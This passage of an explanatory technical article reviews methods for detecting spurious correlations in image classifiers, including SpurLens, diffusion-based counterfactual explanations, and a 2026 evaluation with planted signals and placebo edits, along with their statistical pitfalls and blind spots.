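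Reporting only the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect. To measure this exaggeration, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. On COCO, this gave average gaps of 8 to 11 percentage points for four models, compared with 15 to 20 for SpurLens. More than half of a typical SpurLens gap could therefore come from selecting the largest one. For Qwen2-VL on a smaller collection, the SpurLens gap was barely larger than the one from random ranking, at 5.9 points compared with 5.3.

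The more guesses a tool tests, the more likely it is to accept a wrong one by chance. If 20 wrong guesses each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies a statistical correction for this problem when searching automatically for a model's behaviors. Its examples include biases in image generators, such as drawing ginger cats more often for prompts about gentle cats than for prompts about aggressive ones.

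SpurLens also doesn't edit photographs. Fire hydrants in streets and fire hydrants in warehouses may differ in size and lighting as well as surroundings, so a gap between the two groups is weaker evidence that the surroundings are the cause than a change produced by editing them would be.

Hosseini and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the first, people checked whether the cue was present in the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked photographs, and they agreed with the detection program about 93% of the time on COCO and 89% on ImageNet. In the second, the researchers used people's labels to recalculate the gaps for 20 pairs of objects and cues, and the results correlated almost perfectly with the originals (r = 0.988). Both studies validate the measurement of a cue that SpurLens had already proposed, but they do not test whether it proposed the cue that matters most. Without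 planted flaws, there was no known right answer to compare its proposals with.

### Changing a photograph until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image shows what would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. The method starts from a real image, as an attribution map does, but generates the change, as feature synthesis does. An engineer could take an untagged film of a healthy knee and ask for a version that the network would call Grade 2. If the result has a hospital tag but no bone spurs, she has found the flaw without needing any tagged films. Delzer and Bender make the more general point that a change to something with no causal link to the class may indicate a shortcut.

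The difficulty is that tiny adversarial changes also switch the prediction. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid them with a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their method adds noise to the photograph, up to the halfway point of a 200-step process, and then removes it again. At each step, it nudges the image in the direction

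0.1 · g/‖g‖ − 0.15 · h/‖h‖

where g is the gradient of the target class's log-probability and h is the gradient of the distance from the original photograph. The first term pushes towards the new class, and the second keeps the rest of the image unchanged.

For an ordinary classifier, the gradient g looks like noise, and the method produced hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, and use its gradient, rotated to within 30 degrees of the first classifier's. A direction 30 degrees from the steepest one still raises the probability at 87% of the maximum rate, so the change remains relevant to the classifier under investigation.

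This solution can miss an unknown signal. The recognizable part of the change may come mostly from the second classifier, so a tag that only the first classifier relies on might not appear. The diffusion model also has to be able to draw the tag, which is unlikely if it was trained on X-rays without tags.

In a study, 20 users judged the changes meaningful in 62% of the images, compared with 48% and 39% for two earlier methods, but considered only 35% realistic. They rated the images and did not have to find a flaw in the classifier.

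Other researchers have applied counterfactuals directly to spurious correlations. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method, which works only on classifiers that resist adversarial changes, to detect unwanted behavior caused by spurious features in ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues adapted the diffusion method to add a feature they already suspected of being spurious. When the method added graffiti to photographs, without adding any part of a freight car, the prediction changed to "freight car".

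Later methods have expanded the technique. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use attribution to choose the region to change and a diffusion model to fill it in, without needing a second classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites DiG-IN, a 2024 tool that uses diffusion guidance to make counterfactuals, visualize neurons and find differences between classifiers. Finding those differences could be useful to an engineer who has a normal model for comparison.

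Researchers still test these tools on planted correlations. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats by the fireboats' water jets, a shortcut documented in earlier work. A classifier trained on the ordinary photographs was already at least 99.6% accurate, which left nothing to repair. The researchers had to remove fireboats without jets and lifeboats with jets from the training data to make the shortcut matter.

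### A 2026 test with planted signals

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested a full loop of generating test images and checking guesses on networks with planted spurious correlations. One collection, used for telling waterbirds from landbirds, had pictures of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a watermark matched the label 90% of the time. The labels were correct, as with the hospital tag.

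The tool compares images that the network misclassifies, or barely gets right, with those the network classifies most confidently. Other models caption both sets, look for differences and turn them into guesses, such as "a sea background". To test these guesses, the tool edits the images and measures how the network's score changes.

In four of five runs on the bird images, the tool found both the background and the watermark in the first round. In the fifth, it found only the background at first, and found the watermark after Alavi retrained the network to ignore the background. Repairing one fault and searching again can therefore reveal a signal that a stronger one had hidden.

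These runs used a ready-made set of edits, which included swapping the background and adding or removing the watermark. The tool only had to match its guesses to edits that were already correct. Alavi notes that this does not test whether the tool can discover new ones.

The checking step contributed less than one might expect. Over nine runs on three collections, it accepted all 89 first-round guesses that it could test. Alavi then tried placebo edits, such as replacing one water scene with another or moving a watermark without removing it. The original test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30. It had started from the images with the most extreme scores, and almost any large edit makes such scores less extreme. A better measure is

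effect of the signal = change after the real edit − change after a placebo edit

In one run on the birds, removing a signal lowered the score by 5.55 on average, and a placebo lowered it by 0.60. With placebos as the comparison, the test confirmed every real signal and none of the false ones. Alavi added this comparison after seeing the first results.

Another of Alavi's experiments shows why a tool should measure scores and not just count changed predictions. A cat-versus-dog classifier had learned eight signals that all indicated the same answer. Changing one rarely altered the prediction, because the other seven were enough to keep it the same. Counting changed predictions found no signal in three of five runs, while measuring the score found all eight in every run. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score counts changed predictions, so it could miss such signals too.

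### Signals that a tool can't name or draw

These tools can only test the guesses they produce. When Alavi replaced the ready-made edits with an image generator, the first run on the birds produced no guess about a watermark, even though the captioning model had instructions to mention any visible watermark. The tool therefore didn't test for the watermark and missed it.

A guess would probably not have helped, because the three image editors that Alavi tried succeeded in adding or removing a watermark at most 9% of the time. Failed edits dilute the measured effect:

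measured effect = share of edits that succeed × true effect

If a watermark changed the score by 5 points, an editor that succeeded 9% of the time would show an effect of 0.45 points, less than the placebo, so the tool would reject a correct guess. Automatic checks of the edits don't reliably prevent this. On another bird collection, a vision-language model reported that 92.5% of the edits had worked, but only 53% of the edits it accepted had produced the intended background.

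A tool's rules can also exclude a signal from the start. SpurLens discards "sunlight" because no particular pixels make it up, and the same rule would exclude a blurred background. One part of Alavi's tool never mentioned gender in a face dataset where gender was the spurious signal, because its instructions ruled out the identity of the main subject.

Using several language models might widen the search. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 for cues, only 42% to 52% of the suggestions closely matched one of GPT-4's. They interpret this as substantial overlap, but each model also proposed many cues that GPT-4 did not.

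An image generator's biases can also hide a signal. When asked for a person wearing a tie, SAIA's generator almost always produced a man. If a classifier depends on the presence of men to recognize ties, images that show only men can't reveal it. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the strength of this bias. SAIA found the dependence every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favored men.

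TextCAVs also misses signals that are not in its word list, and FEUD misses anything its diffusion model can't generate. Attribution maps and synthesized pictures could supply the loop with guesses that a language model would not make by itself, but someone would still have to put them into words. Even a correct description of a scanner's faint signature would not help if no image editor could reproduce it.
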